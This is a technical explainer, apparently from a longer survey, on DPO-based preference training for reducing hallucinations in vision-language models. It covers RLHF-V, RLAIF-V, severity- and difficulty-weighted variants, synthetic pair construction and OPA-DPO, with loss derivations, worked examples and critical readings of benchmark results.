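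$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalizing term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to minimize becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^{*}$. So $\pi^{*}$ is the best possible model under this objective. Nobody can compute it directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. DPO avoids the problem by solving the definition of $\pi^{*}$ for the reward:

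$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

As in LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, the probability that a person prefers $y^{+}$ to $y^{-}$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-}))$. Both answers respond to the same image and question, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction cancels it. Replacing $\pi^{*}$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives the DPO loss:

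$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Computing the DPO loss requires only the probabilities that two models assign to answers already in the dataset, so the model being trained doesn't have to generate any text.

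Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 nats relative to the reference model and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so the preferred answer is now about 7 times as probable as before and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable.) The margin is $0.1 \times (2-(-3)) = 0.5$, which corresponds to a 62% probability that the preferred answer is better. The loss is $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$, down from 0.69 before training.

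The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. It would also be 0.47 if the preferred answer had lost 1 nat and the rejected one 6. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that both probabilities can fall during training while the loss improves, which shifts probability towards answers outside the pair.

The two answers in a correction pair are identical up to the first corrected word, so those tokens contribute equally to both terms and cancel. Any later words that match follow different text, so their probabilities can differ and they cancel only approximately.

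### Giving corrected words more weight

Plain DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens with equal weight. Yu and colleagues argue that the corrected segments carry more information about what people want, and their variant, dense DPO, counts those tokens more heavily. It replaces the log-probability of an answer, for both the trained and the reference model, with

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}) + \gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|$$

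where $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $y_c$ the set of corrected ones, and $\gamma$ the extra weight, which Yu and colleagues set to 5. In an answer of 60 tokens with 6 in corrected segments, $N$ is $54 + 5\times 6 = 84$. The corrected tokens then carry 30/84 of the weight, or 36%, where plain DPO would give them 10%.

The normalizer $N$ turns the sum into a weighted average. Without it, an answer with more tokens, or more corrected ones, could have a larger score difference just because it had more terms. Dividing by $N$ also shrinks the scores. In the 60-token answer, a gain of 2 nats on the corrected tokens counts as 0.12, and the same gain on unchanged tokens counts as 0.02. The $\beta$ of 0.5 that Yu and colleagues used is therefore not comparable with a $\beta$ of 0.5 in plain DPO.

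Several later methods reuse the idea. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) uses this segment-weighted score as one of several terms in its loss. It identifies the segments automatically as stretches of the rejected answer that don't appear in the preferred one. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) goes further in one part of its loss and counts only the tokens that describe an edited detail of the image. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) adds a term for the span where the two answers diverge most.

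### Fewer false objects, but many other errors

Training took less than an hour on eight A100 processors. Yu and colleagues tested RLHF-V on Object HalBench and on their own set of 146 questions, MHumanEval, for which people marked every hallucinated segment in the answers. All figures in the table are hallucination rates.

| Model | Object HalBench, per answer | Object HalBench, per object mention | Human evaluation, object errors | Human evaluation, all error types |
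|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin (base model) | 50.5% | 24.5% | 33.6% | 74.7% |
| RLHF-V | 12.2% | 7.5% | 21.9% | 55.5% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 38.1% | 18.9% | 37.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4V (2023) | 13.6% | 7.3% | 22.6% | 45.9% |

The share of answers with an object hallucination fell by three quarters on Object HalBench, but the share with any error fell by only a quarter under human evaluation. Most of the gap comes from what each test counts. Object HalBench counts only invented objects, and nearly 60% of the errors annotators corrected in Muffin's answers were not about objects. A single error also makes an answer fail the human evaluation, so an answer that no longer includes an invented chair still fails if it miscounts the people.

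Even for objects alone, the human evaluation shows a smaller improvement, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The paper's abstract reports this 34.8% relative reduction as the fall in the hallucination rate. People can spot false objects outside COCO's 80 categories. The questions also differ, since 96 of the 146 come from MMHal-Bench, which is mostly short-answer, and only 50 call for the long descriptions used in Object HalBench.

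Yu and colleagues had people judge hallucinations in the MMHal-Bench answers because GPT-4 proved unreliable at detecting them. RLHF-V hallucinated in 52.1% of answers, compared with 68.8% for Muffin and 65.6% for LLaVA-RLHF. LLaVA-1.5, which had no preference training, also hallucinated in 52.1%, so a better base model could evidently reduce hallucination on these questions as much as the corrections did.

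Neither test in the table measures coverage, but other figures suggest that part of the gain comes from naming fewer objects. GPT-4V named 2.1 times as many objects per answer as RLHF-V, so their similar rates on Object HalBench do not reflect equal performance. On LLaVA-Bench, RLHF-V scored lower than Muffin on detailed description (75.3 against 79.7) and complex reasoning (91.6 against 97.7), but higher on conversation (93.1 against 89.3). *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports AMBER coverage of 46.1% for RLHF-V, 51.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and 67.1% for GPT-4V. It gives no figure for Muffin, so the effect of training on coverage remains unknown.

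Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned RLHF-V on 1,200 long descriptions written by GPT-4V, after which it named 1.8 times as many objects. The share of answers with an object error more than doubled, from 21.9% to 45.2%, and the share with any error rose to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's. They attribute this to training on examples far beyond a model's own visual ability, which teaches it to add details it can't detect. This is plausible, and it means that such a model can achieve a low hallucination rate by keeping its answers short.

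Yu and colleagues also tested the effect of the language prior. They picked the ten most frequent objects in each of four scenes (living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets) and compared how often models hallucinated those objects in general and in the matching scene. The rate was higher in the matching scene by an average of 1.7 percentage points for RLHF-V, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5. They take RLHF-V's small increase as evidence that it resists hallucinating objects that are typical of a scene. But its general rate was only about 4%, compared with 22% for LLaVA-1.5, so both models' rates rose by a little over 40% in relative terms.

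### How much came from the corrections

Besides the corrections, two changes to the training data contributed to the result. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs with human-written answers, to counteract errors in Muffin's machine-written instruction data. They also stopped cropping training images at random. Cropping adds variety, but it can remove an object that the paired text still mentions, which teaches the model to describe things that aren't in the image.

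| Version | Object errors | Position errors | Number errors | All error types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned on VQAv2 only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| RLHF-V with plain DPO | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 57.5% |
| RLHF-V | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |
| RLHF-V with random cropping | 18.5% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 59.6% |

Fine-tuning on VQAv2 produced half of the total improvement, before any training on corrections. It mostly reduced number errors and did not reduce object errors, so all of the reduction in object errors came from preference training. Switching from plain to dense DPO lowered the overall rate by another 2 points, which is three answers out of 146. With so few questions, the sampling error is about 8 points either way, so this test can't establish that weighting the corrected tokens helps. It also can't establish the effect of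 cropping, which raised the overall rate by 4 points but lowered object errors. Cropping did reduce accuracy on the much larger VQAv2 test, from 80.0% to 77.1%.

The evidence that corrections beat rankings is stronger. When Yu and colleagues replaced their data with 2,200 of the hallucination comparisons collected for LLaVA-RLHF, the model did about as well as it had with only 200 corrections. Part of this advantage may come from which model wrote the answers, since the corrected answers started out as Muffin's own and the LLaVA-RLHF comparisons used answers from LLaVA. Training LLaVA on the corrections reduced its hallucination rate by only 5.9% in relative terms. Corrected answers can be improbable under the model being trained, a problem that a later method, OPA-DPO, tries to address.

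Correcting answers by hand is also slow, and later methods such as RLAIF-V replace the annotators with AI models.

### Weighting errors by severity

RLHF-V treats an invented person and a slightly wrong colour alike, as long as each takes up the same number of words. Xiao and colleagues proposed a method, HSA-DPO, that gives more weight to serious errors. GPT-4 and GPT-4V rated the errors in each sentence as minor (1 point), moderate (2) or major (3), and a smaller model learned to do the same. LLaVA then rewrote the faulty answers. The average severity $s$, which counts error-free sentences as 0, multiplies the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss:

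$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - s\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

If the two rewards have different weights, the normalizing term no longer cancels as it does in plain DPO, and the loss omits what is left of it. The opening words shared by a correction pair don't cancel either, so when $s$ is above 1, the model can reduce its loss by making that correct opening less probable. The weighting is best seen as a heuristic that has to be justified by experiments.

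Xu, Zhu and colleagues presented HD-DPO at the AAAI conference in 2026, in *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*. It uses the same loss with a more elaborate score. GPT-4V finds and corrects the errors, then the model in training checks each faulty sentence. The sentence gets 0.5 if the model recognizes the error unaided, 1 if it does so only after reading GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it still doesn't. This is multiplied by a second factor, which starts at 1, rises by 0.5 for each additional type of error in the sentence, and is multiplied by 1.2 if an object is involved. Errors therefore count more when the model has more trouble recognizing them. For example, an invented object in the wrong place that the model never recognizes scores $1.5 \times 1.5 \times 1.2 = 2.7$. During training, HD-DPO also amplifies the parts of the image that the corrected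 sentences describe, in proportion to the severity of the errors.

Xu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 images, chosen because adding noise to them made the model's descriptions less reliable. The share of captions mentioning an absent object fell from 47.3% to 4.1%. Nearly all of the drop came from the preference pairs, not the severity weighting. Plain DPO on 5,000 random images reached 6.1%, choosing the images lowered this to 5.6%, and adding the severity weight lowered it to 4.5%. The weight had a larger effect on MMHal-Bench, where the hallucination rate fell from 49% to 44%, or about five questions. Xu and colleagues give no coverage figures, so it isn't clear how much the model still described.

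### Weighting pairs by difficulty

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue in *DA-DPO* that DPO focuses too much on pairs with obvious differences, so they adjust for how hard each pair is to tell apart. They estimate this difficulty with two existing models. CLIP scores how well each answer matches the image, and LLaVA-1.5-7B measures how much more probable one answer is than the other. A large gap in either measure indicates an easy pair. The method converts both gaps to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, weighted by each model's reliability, to get a multiplier $\hat\beta$ between 1 and 2 for the pair's margin.

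Easy pairs get the larger multiplier, which makes the loss flatten out sooner, so once the model separates an easy pair well, that pair has little further influence. Early in training, however, a larger multiplier strengthens the updates. With the paper's base $\beta$ of 0.2, a pair with a multiplier of 2 gets stronger updates than one with a multiplier of 1 until the gap between its answers reaches about 4.4 nats.

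The table compares plain DPO with the weighted versions. It includes a November 2026 test from *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026), which trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 8,386 of the preference pairs released with HSA-DPO. The hallucination columns give the share of descriptions that name an absent object, and coverage comes from AMBER. Results are comparable only within a row.

| Weighting and source | Hallucination: base | Plain DPO | Weighted | Coverage: base | Plain DPO | Weighted |
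|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, Xiao and colleagues | 46.3% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| Severity (loss only), Xu and colleagues | 47.3% | 5.6% | 4.5% | – | – | – |
| Severity, Alqahtani and colleagues | 53.0% | 37.7% | 38.0% | 51.7% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Difficulty, machine-made pairs | 54.7% | 43.3% | 39.7% | 51.0% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| Difficulty, LLaVA-RLHF comparisons | 54.7% | 58.3% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 50.8% | 50.7% |

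Severity weighting adds little to plain DPO in any of these experiments, and nothing in the most recent one. Alqahtani and colleagues also tried a version that requires a wider gap between the answers when the error is severe, trained on pairs that AI judges had checked. It reached 36.0%, but coverage fell slightly further, to 49.6%. Even for the most severe errors, the extra gap shifted the margin by only 0.05, a tenth of the margin in the worked example above. The team ran each version once and cautions that its design can't separate the effect of the weighting from that of the checked data.

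Xiao and colleagues' comparisons suggest that locating errors matters much more than grading them. When LLaVA rewrote the answers without being told where the errors were, the trained model still hallucinated in 42.1% of descriptions. Training on GPT-4V's coarser feedback lowered the rate to 17.0%, with coverage of 53.6%, about 6 points higher than with the detailed corrections. Some of the advantage of detailed corrections therefore coincides with naming fewer objects.

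Difficulty weighting has better support. On the machine-made pairs, plain DPO damaged the model's general abilities, lowering accuracy on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, from 62.0% to 45.3%. With DA-DPO, accuracy was 59.8%. Deleting the easiest half of the pairs helped less, at 56.3%, probably because it also removed useful examples. On the human comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF, the share of AMBER answers with any hallucination was 33.7% after plain DPO and 27.6% after DA-DPO. Coverage was almost identical, so naming fewer objects can't explain that gain. The result was less clear for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a stronger model trained on the machine-made pairs. DA-DPO lowered its AMBER hallucination rate from 70.4% to 51.8%, but coverage also fell, from 74.8% to 64.1%.

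## RLAIF-V: preference labels from an AI model

RLHF-V depended on people to correct answers by hand. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), much of the same team, had an open vision-language model judge the answers instead. Other groups had already used GPT-4V as the judge, but that approach mostly passes a stronger model's abilities on to a weaker one. Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether a judge of similar ability would do, and even whether a model could judge its own answers.

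### From sampled answers to preference pairs

The model in training first answers the same question about the same image several times. Only the random seed changes, so the answers share a style and differ mainly in wording and content. A small language model then splits each answer into simple factual claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. The judge sees the image and one question at a time, and its probabilities of answering yes and no become $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$. The score of an answer $y$ is minus the number of claims $c$ that the judge rejects:

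$$S(y) = -\,\big|\{\,c \in y : p_{\text{no}}(c) > p_{\text{yes}}(c)\,\}\big|$$

Suppose a photograph shows a grey cat asleep on a blue sofa with one cushion. The model gives two answers:

- Answer 1: "A grey cat is asleep on a blue sofa with two cushions."
- Answer 2: "A grey cat is sitting up on a blue sofa with one cushion, and a dog lies on the floor."

With invented probabilities, the judging might go like this:

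| Answer | Claim | $p_{\text{yes}}$ | $p_{\text{no}}$ | Judge | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cat is grey | 0.97 | 0.02 | accepts | true |
| 1 | The cat is asleep | 0.91 | 0.07 | accepts | true |
| 1 | The sofa is blue | 0.95 | 0.03 | accepts | true |
| 1 | There are two cushions | 0.58 | 0.39 | accepts | false |
| 2 | The cat is grey | 0.97 | 0.02 | accepts | true |
| 2 | The cat is sitting up | 0.21 | 0.76 | rejects | false |
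| 2 | The sofa is blue | 0.95 | 0.03 | accepts | true |
| 2 | There is one cushion | 0.44 | 0.52 | rejects | true |
| 2 | A dog lies on the floor | 0.08 | 0.90 | rejects | false |

Answer 1 scores 0 and answer 2 scores −3, so answer 1 becomes the preferred answer in a pair. This order is correct because answer 1 has one real error and answer 2 has two. But the judge miscounted the cushions, so DPO will train the model to favour "two cushions" over "one cushion", along with the other differences between the answers.

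The score gives no credit for correct claims, so an answer with three claims and one error scores better than an answer with ten claims and two errors, although the second has the lower error rate. Yu and colleagues also tried scoring by the percentage of rejected claims, but the resulting model hallucinated objects in 27.1% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, compared with 13.3% when they used the count of rejected claims. To keep the count from rewarding short answers, they drop pairs in which the preferred answer is too short, until the average difference in length is under one word. This doesn't balance the number of objects described, so a preferred answer could still mention fewer objects and make up the length with remarks about the mood of the scene, which the claim splitter ignores.

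RLAIF-V keeps at most two pairs per question and trains the model on them with DPO. The updated model then generates new answers for the next round, because the old pairs contain mistakes it may no longer make. Both models in the main experiments went through four rounds of 4,000 questions. Even without human labelers, collecting the data for the 7B model took 48 hours on eight A100 processors, while training took 6.

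### Fewer false objects again, and a model that labels itself

Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with LLaVA-NeXT 34B, a larger and newer model, as the judge. They also trained OmniLMM, a 12B model, with itself as the judge. Each figure in the table is the share of answers that contain a hallucination.

| Model | Judge | Object HalBench | Human evaluation, all error types | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
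| LLaVA-1.5 7B | – | 54.5% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| RLAIF-V 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 10.5% | 44.5% | 32.3% |
| OmniLMM 12B | – | 19.4% | 52.7% | 36.5% |
| RLAIF-V 12B | itself | 4.5% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | – | 12.6% | 53.4% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4V | – | 13.6% | 45.9% | 28.1% |

On Object HalBench, the hallucination rate fell by 80.7% in relative terms for the 7B model and by 76.8% for the 12B model. Under human evaluation, both models' rates fell by only about a third, and RLHF-V showed a similar gap. The 7B model also had a lower rate on Object HalBench than its own judge, which is possible because checking a single claim is easier than writing a long description without errors. For the self-labeling model, the drop on MMHal-Bench is only four answers out of 96.

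The AMBER evaluation used only yes-or-no questions, so it didn't measure coverage, but a comparison with GPT-4V gives some evidence about usefulness. On 261 questions, GPT-4 compared the two models' answers using a long, human-checked description of each image. Training raised the 12B model's win rate on trustworthiness, meaning fewer hallucinations, from 45.4% to 54.8%, and its overall win rate from 16.5% to 25.9%. Training therefore reduced hallucinations without making the answers less useful, though a model can beat GPT-4V on hallucination and still be a much worse assistant. Yes-or-no accuracy on AMBER also rose, but Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, found that the public 7B model scored 78.9 on POPE, against 85.9 for LLaVA-1.5.

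Splitting answers into claims mattered a great deal. When LLaVA-NeXT graded whole answers from a long list of criteria, human evaluators agreed with 66.7% of the resulting pairs, and the trained model hallucinated in 53.1% of its descriptions, hardly fewer than before training. With claims, agreement was 96.7% and the hallucination rate 20.6%. The same amount of data from VL-Feedback, a dataset that GPT-4V labeled, gave 92.3% and 37.9%. (A pair counts as agreed if the preferred answer is at least as good as the other, so even random labels would pass more than half the time.)

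Sampling both answers from the same model also mattered. When Yu and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with more accurate, human-written corrections from the RLHF-V data, the hallucination rate rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. None of the original answers in that data came from LLaVA-1.5, so the corrections differed from its own answers in more than accuracy. The experiments with OPA-DPO examine this problem directly. Sharing data between models can still work, since pairs from OmniLMM's first round also reduced hallucination in four other models, including LLaVA-1.5 7B.

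### Picking the best of several answers

The log-ratio in the DPO loss also works as a reward after training, and Yu and colleagues use it to choose among several sampled answers. The plain sum over tokens tends to favour short answers, so they divide by the number of tokens $T$:

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

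Suppose one answer has 50 tokens with an average log-ratio of −0.020 and another has 100 tokens with an average of −0.015. The sums are −1.0 and −1.5, so the short answer scores higher by the sum and the long one scores higher by the average. Choosing among 64 answers from LLaVA-1.5 by the sum gave answers 7.7 words shorter than an ordinary sample, and choosing by the average gave answers 3.9 words longer.

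Choosing the best of 32 answers lowered the 7B model's human-evaluated hallucination rate from 44.5% to 39.7%. For the 12B model, choosing the best of 16 lowered it from 35.6% to 29.5%. The 12B model's rate on Object HalBench stayed at 4.5%, so the improvement was in something that benchmark doesn't measure. The 12B model's reward also helped to choose among answers from LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, which had no RLAIF-V training. This method requires the system to generate 16 or 32 answers for each one it shows.

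### Making the better or worse answer to order

A program can also create preference pairs without a judge, by repairing an answer or deliberately damaging it. The type of edit determines which version is better, so the two don't need to be compared.

HA-DPO, introduced in *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), builds preference pairs by correcting the model's own image descriptions. The model described images from Visual Genome, a dataset with detailed human annotations, and GPT-4 used the annotations to correct each description. Only the corrected version sounded like GPT-4, so DPO could learn the style instead of the facts. In early runs, the model lost the ability to answer questions and repeated the same word or sentence. Zhao and colleagues solved this by having GPT-4 rewrite both versions in the same style.

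Their headline result shows why the yes ratio matters. On the easiest POPE setting, MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 51% to 86%, while the share of questions it answered yes to fell from 98.7% to 42.2%. In its descriptions, the share of sentences with a hallucination fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%. The POPE gain came mostly from the model learning to answer no. LLaVA-1.5, which started with a yes ratio near 50% in that setting, gained one point.

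POVID does the opposite and makes good answers worse to create the rejected ones. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) took 17,000 answers from LLaVA's instruction data as the preferred ones and had GPT-4V insert plausible errors, such as an object that often appears alongside those in the picture. In a second stage, they added noise to the image during training. At each position, the model picks the most probable next token given the noisy image and the correct answer so far. Where the picture is hard to make out, the model relies on its language prior, and the loss makes those tokens less likely.

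The share of captions from LLaVA-1.5 that mentioned an absent object fell from 66.8% to 31.8%. Inserted errors alone brought it to 39.6% and noise alone to 50.4%, so both contribute. One weakness is that training also favors any mistakes in LLaVA's instruction data.

APASI uses no outside models. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep the model's own description, errors included, as the preferred answer and make a worse copy of it as the rejected one. They first count how often objects appear together across all the model's descriptions. They then replace about a fifth of the sentences, more often late ones, with sentences about an object that usually appears with those already mentioned. The model writes each new sentence without the image as input, continuing from an opening such as "There is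 a" followed by the object's name.

On LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.0% to 38.1%, and to 23.2% with more images. The choice of object mattered, since random absent objects gave a rate of 44.4%. With no object to guide the sentence, the rate rose to 66.7%, because the model then didn't reliably write a false sentence, so some pairs had no worse answer.

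Lu and colleagues check that the inserted object is missing from the model's description, but not that it is missing from the image. If the model overlooked a real fork, the "hallucinated" sentence about a fork is true, and training teaches the model to keep leaving the fork out. Their main results include AMBER's hallucination figures but not its coverage figures, which would show such omissions.

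Damaged answers can also differ from the originals in ways unrelated to truth. Wadhawan and colleagues found that the rejected answer was longer in 76% of POVID's pairs, so a model could do well on them partly by preferring shorter answers. A model trained on POVID learned to distinguish the two answers in each pair almost at once, which suggests that it was using such cues. In RLAIF-V, the rejected answer was longer in 55% of pairs, which is close to balanced. The two answers in each RLAIF-V pair differ in many words, but mostly because they are sampled separately, which adds noise more than bias. To reduce irrelevant differences, Wadhawan and colleagues have a language model change only the words that make a correct answer correct ("four planes" to "six planes"). Their pairs differ by 3 tokens on average, compared with 15 to 27 for the four other datasets they measured.

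### Cheaper judges

CLIP's image-text scores can also rank answers, in a fraction of the time a vision-language model needs. In *CLIP-DPO*, Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024) had small models write several captions for each image and scored them with CLIP. They discarded low-scoring captions, as well as long ones because CLIP learned mainly from short text. They then paired captions of similar length whose scores differed clearly. Training LLaVA-1.5 on 750,000 pairs, most of them captions, reduced the share of its AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 36.4% to 16.6%, but coverage also fell, from 51.0% to 47.8%.

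Ouali and colleagues first tested whether CLIP could supply the preference labels. They had GPT-4 add errors to 1,000 good captions and kept the cases where LLaVA-1.5 gave the false caption a higher probability than the true one. CLIP ranked the true caption first in 83% of these cases when the error was an invented object, but in as few as 59% for other types of error. Its labels are therefore useful for objects but rather weak for some other details.

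*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024) combines self-labeling with image matching in a method called CSR. The model writes its answer sentence by sentence, keeping several candidates at each step. Each candidate's score is the probability the model assigns to the sentence, adjusted for how well the text fits the image. Without this adjustment, the model would reward whatever it already found likely, such as mentioning a fork whenever there is a table. The answers with the highest and lowest total scores form a preference pair. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, CSR lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions that mentioned an object absent from the image from 51.0% to 28.0%.

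### When the judge makes the same mistakes

Random labeling mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of preference pairs, but mistakes that the judge shares with the model being trained do not, as LLaVA-RLHF's early reward model showed.

A plausible reason OmniLMM improved by judging itself is that it checks a claim without seeing the text it had written before making that claim. Halfway through a long description of a kitchen, the earlier text makes the model likely to mention a chair. That text is gone when the model gets only the question "Is there a chair?" Self-labeling can therefore remove errors that come from the model's own earlier words, but not errors that it makes however it is asked.

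The judge's overall bias toward yes or no also matters. If it answers yes too readily, false claims pass and many answers tie at zero. Ties produce no pairs, so the missed errors go uncorrected. A bias toward no is more worrying. Each additional claim risks being rejected, so the answer that claims less tends to win, which looks like success on a test that ignores coverage.

Training works better with a stronger judge. When OmniLMM 12B replaced LLaVA-NeXT 34B as the judge for LLaVA-1.5, agreement with people fell from 96.7% to 90.0%, and the trained model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 33.0% instead of 20.6%. Ouali and colleagues tested different scorers on models including MobileVLM-v2, which processes images with a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14. When they also used a ViT-L/14 CLIP for the ranking, the 1.7B model's AMBER score, which combines captions and yes-or-no questions,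 dropped from 81.4 to 79.8. SigLIP, a different network of similar size, raised it to 85.0, and a larger CLIP raised it to 85.3. Ouali and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the scorer, but blind spots shared by the scorer and the model's own CLIP would produce the same pattern. Size alone can't explain it, because SigLIP did better than the ViT-L/14 CLIP at a similar size.

Lu and colleagues also argue that a fixed judge stops being useful once the model has caught up with it, because the judge can't detect the errors that remain. This is their main reason for deliberately creating errors instead of detecting them. The argument is sound for a judge that grades whole answers, but RLAIF-V 7B overtook its judge at writing descriptions. The limit is therefore the judge's ability to check claims, which may be much better than its ability to write descriptions.

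### Training on the test measure

CHAIR-DPO labels preference pairs using CHAIR, a measure that researchers use to test for hallucination. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) sample two answers from the model and run an object detector on the image. They treat the detector's list of objects as the truth and prefer the answer with the lower CHAIR score per object mention. They discard ties, which make up nearly 90% of the pairs. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5 7B. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model.

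| Version | Object HalBench, per answer | AMBER, answers with a hallucination | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 47.4% | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta=0.5$ | 20.1% | 18.4% | 48.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta=0.3$ | 13.1% | 16.2% | 47.4% |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta=0.2$ | 8.6% | 14.7% | 46.6% |

The method needs no language model as a judge, and the drop is among the largest for any method on this base model. But the detector recognizes only COCO's 80 categories, the same ones Object HalBench counts. A low rate there shows that the model has learned what the test rewards, but it is little evidence of accuracy on colours, positions, numbers or objects outside the list. AMBER has its own annotations, so the fall from 35.0% to 14.7% is better evidence, though it too concerns objects.

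CHAIR also never penalizes an omission, and when the detector misses a small object such as a fork, an answer that correctly mentions it counts as hallucinating. The safest policy is therefore to name only what is large and obvious. Each step down in $\beta$ lowers both hallucination and coverage, but later steps remove less hallucination for each point of coverage lost. On AMBER, this reduction is about 5.5 points going from the base model to $\beta=0.5$, and fewer than 2 going from there to $\beta=0.2$.

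One of Compagnoni and colleagues' sample captions shows both effects. LLaVA-1.5 described a woman painting a wall and mentioned a couch, as well as two people and a chair that weren't there. After training, the caption left out the people and the chair and included the woman's glasses, which the original had missed. It also left out the couch, though Compagnoni and colleagues don't count its mention in the original caption as an error.

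## OPA-DPO: why training answers should resemble the model's own

In the RLAIF-V experiments, training on accurate corrections written by people produced a worse model than training on the model's own answers. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that a model learns little through DPO from a preferred answer it would almost never write. They call an answer on-policy if the model is reasonably likely to give it, and off-policy otherwise. Before preference training begins, their method, OPA-DPO (OPA stands for on-policy alignment), makes the model more likely to produce the corrections.

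### Why a rare answer stays rare

The ideal model under a drift penalty, $\pi^{*}$, multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then normalizes. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same image and question $x$, the normalizing term cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(a\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}$$

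Suppose only two answers are possible, one correct and one hallucinated, and the correct one earns 0.5 more reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yang and colleagues use, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by $e^{5} \approx 148$.

| Probability of the correct answer under the reference model | Under the ideal trained model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 0.0001% | 0.015% |

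The correct answer is equally good in every row, but its final probability depends heavily on where it started.

Yang and colleagues go further and say that DPO can never learn an answer whose reference probability is close to zero, because the divergence from the reference model would become infinite. That is true only in the limit where the reference probability goes to zero. A language model gives every answer some probability, and the penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the new and reference probabilities. Raising an answer from one in a billion to 50% adds just under 10 nats of divergence, a penalty of about 1 unit of reward at $\beta = 0.1$, so a large enough reward could outweigh it.

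In practice, DPO's loss can also stop teaching the preferred answer before the model is likely to write it. DPO gives a pair less weight as the margin between its two answers grows, but the margin measures change from the reference model, not how likely the preferred answer has become. For example, if each token of a 100-token correction starts with a probability of 30%, raising them all to 40% adds about 29 nats to the correction's log-probability, which is a margin of 2.9 after scaling by β = 0.1. If the rejected answer hasn't changed, the pair's weight is now about a tenth of what it was, and the model is still very unlikely to write the correction.

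The choice of rejected answer matters too. According to *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), a model's most common hallucinations can remain probable after training on other models' answers, because that training doesn't directly lower their probability. This objection applies to methods such as POVID, which insert errors into good answers.

### How OPA-DPO works

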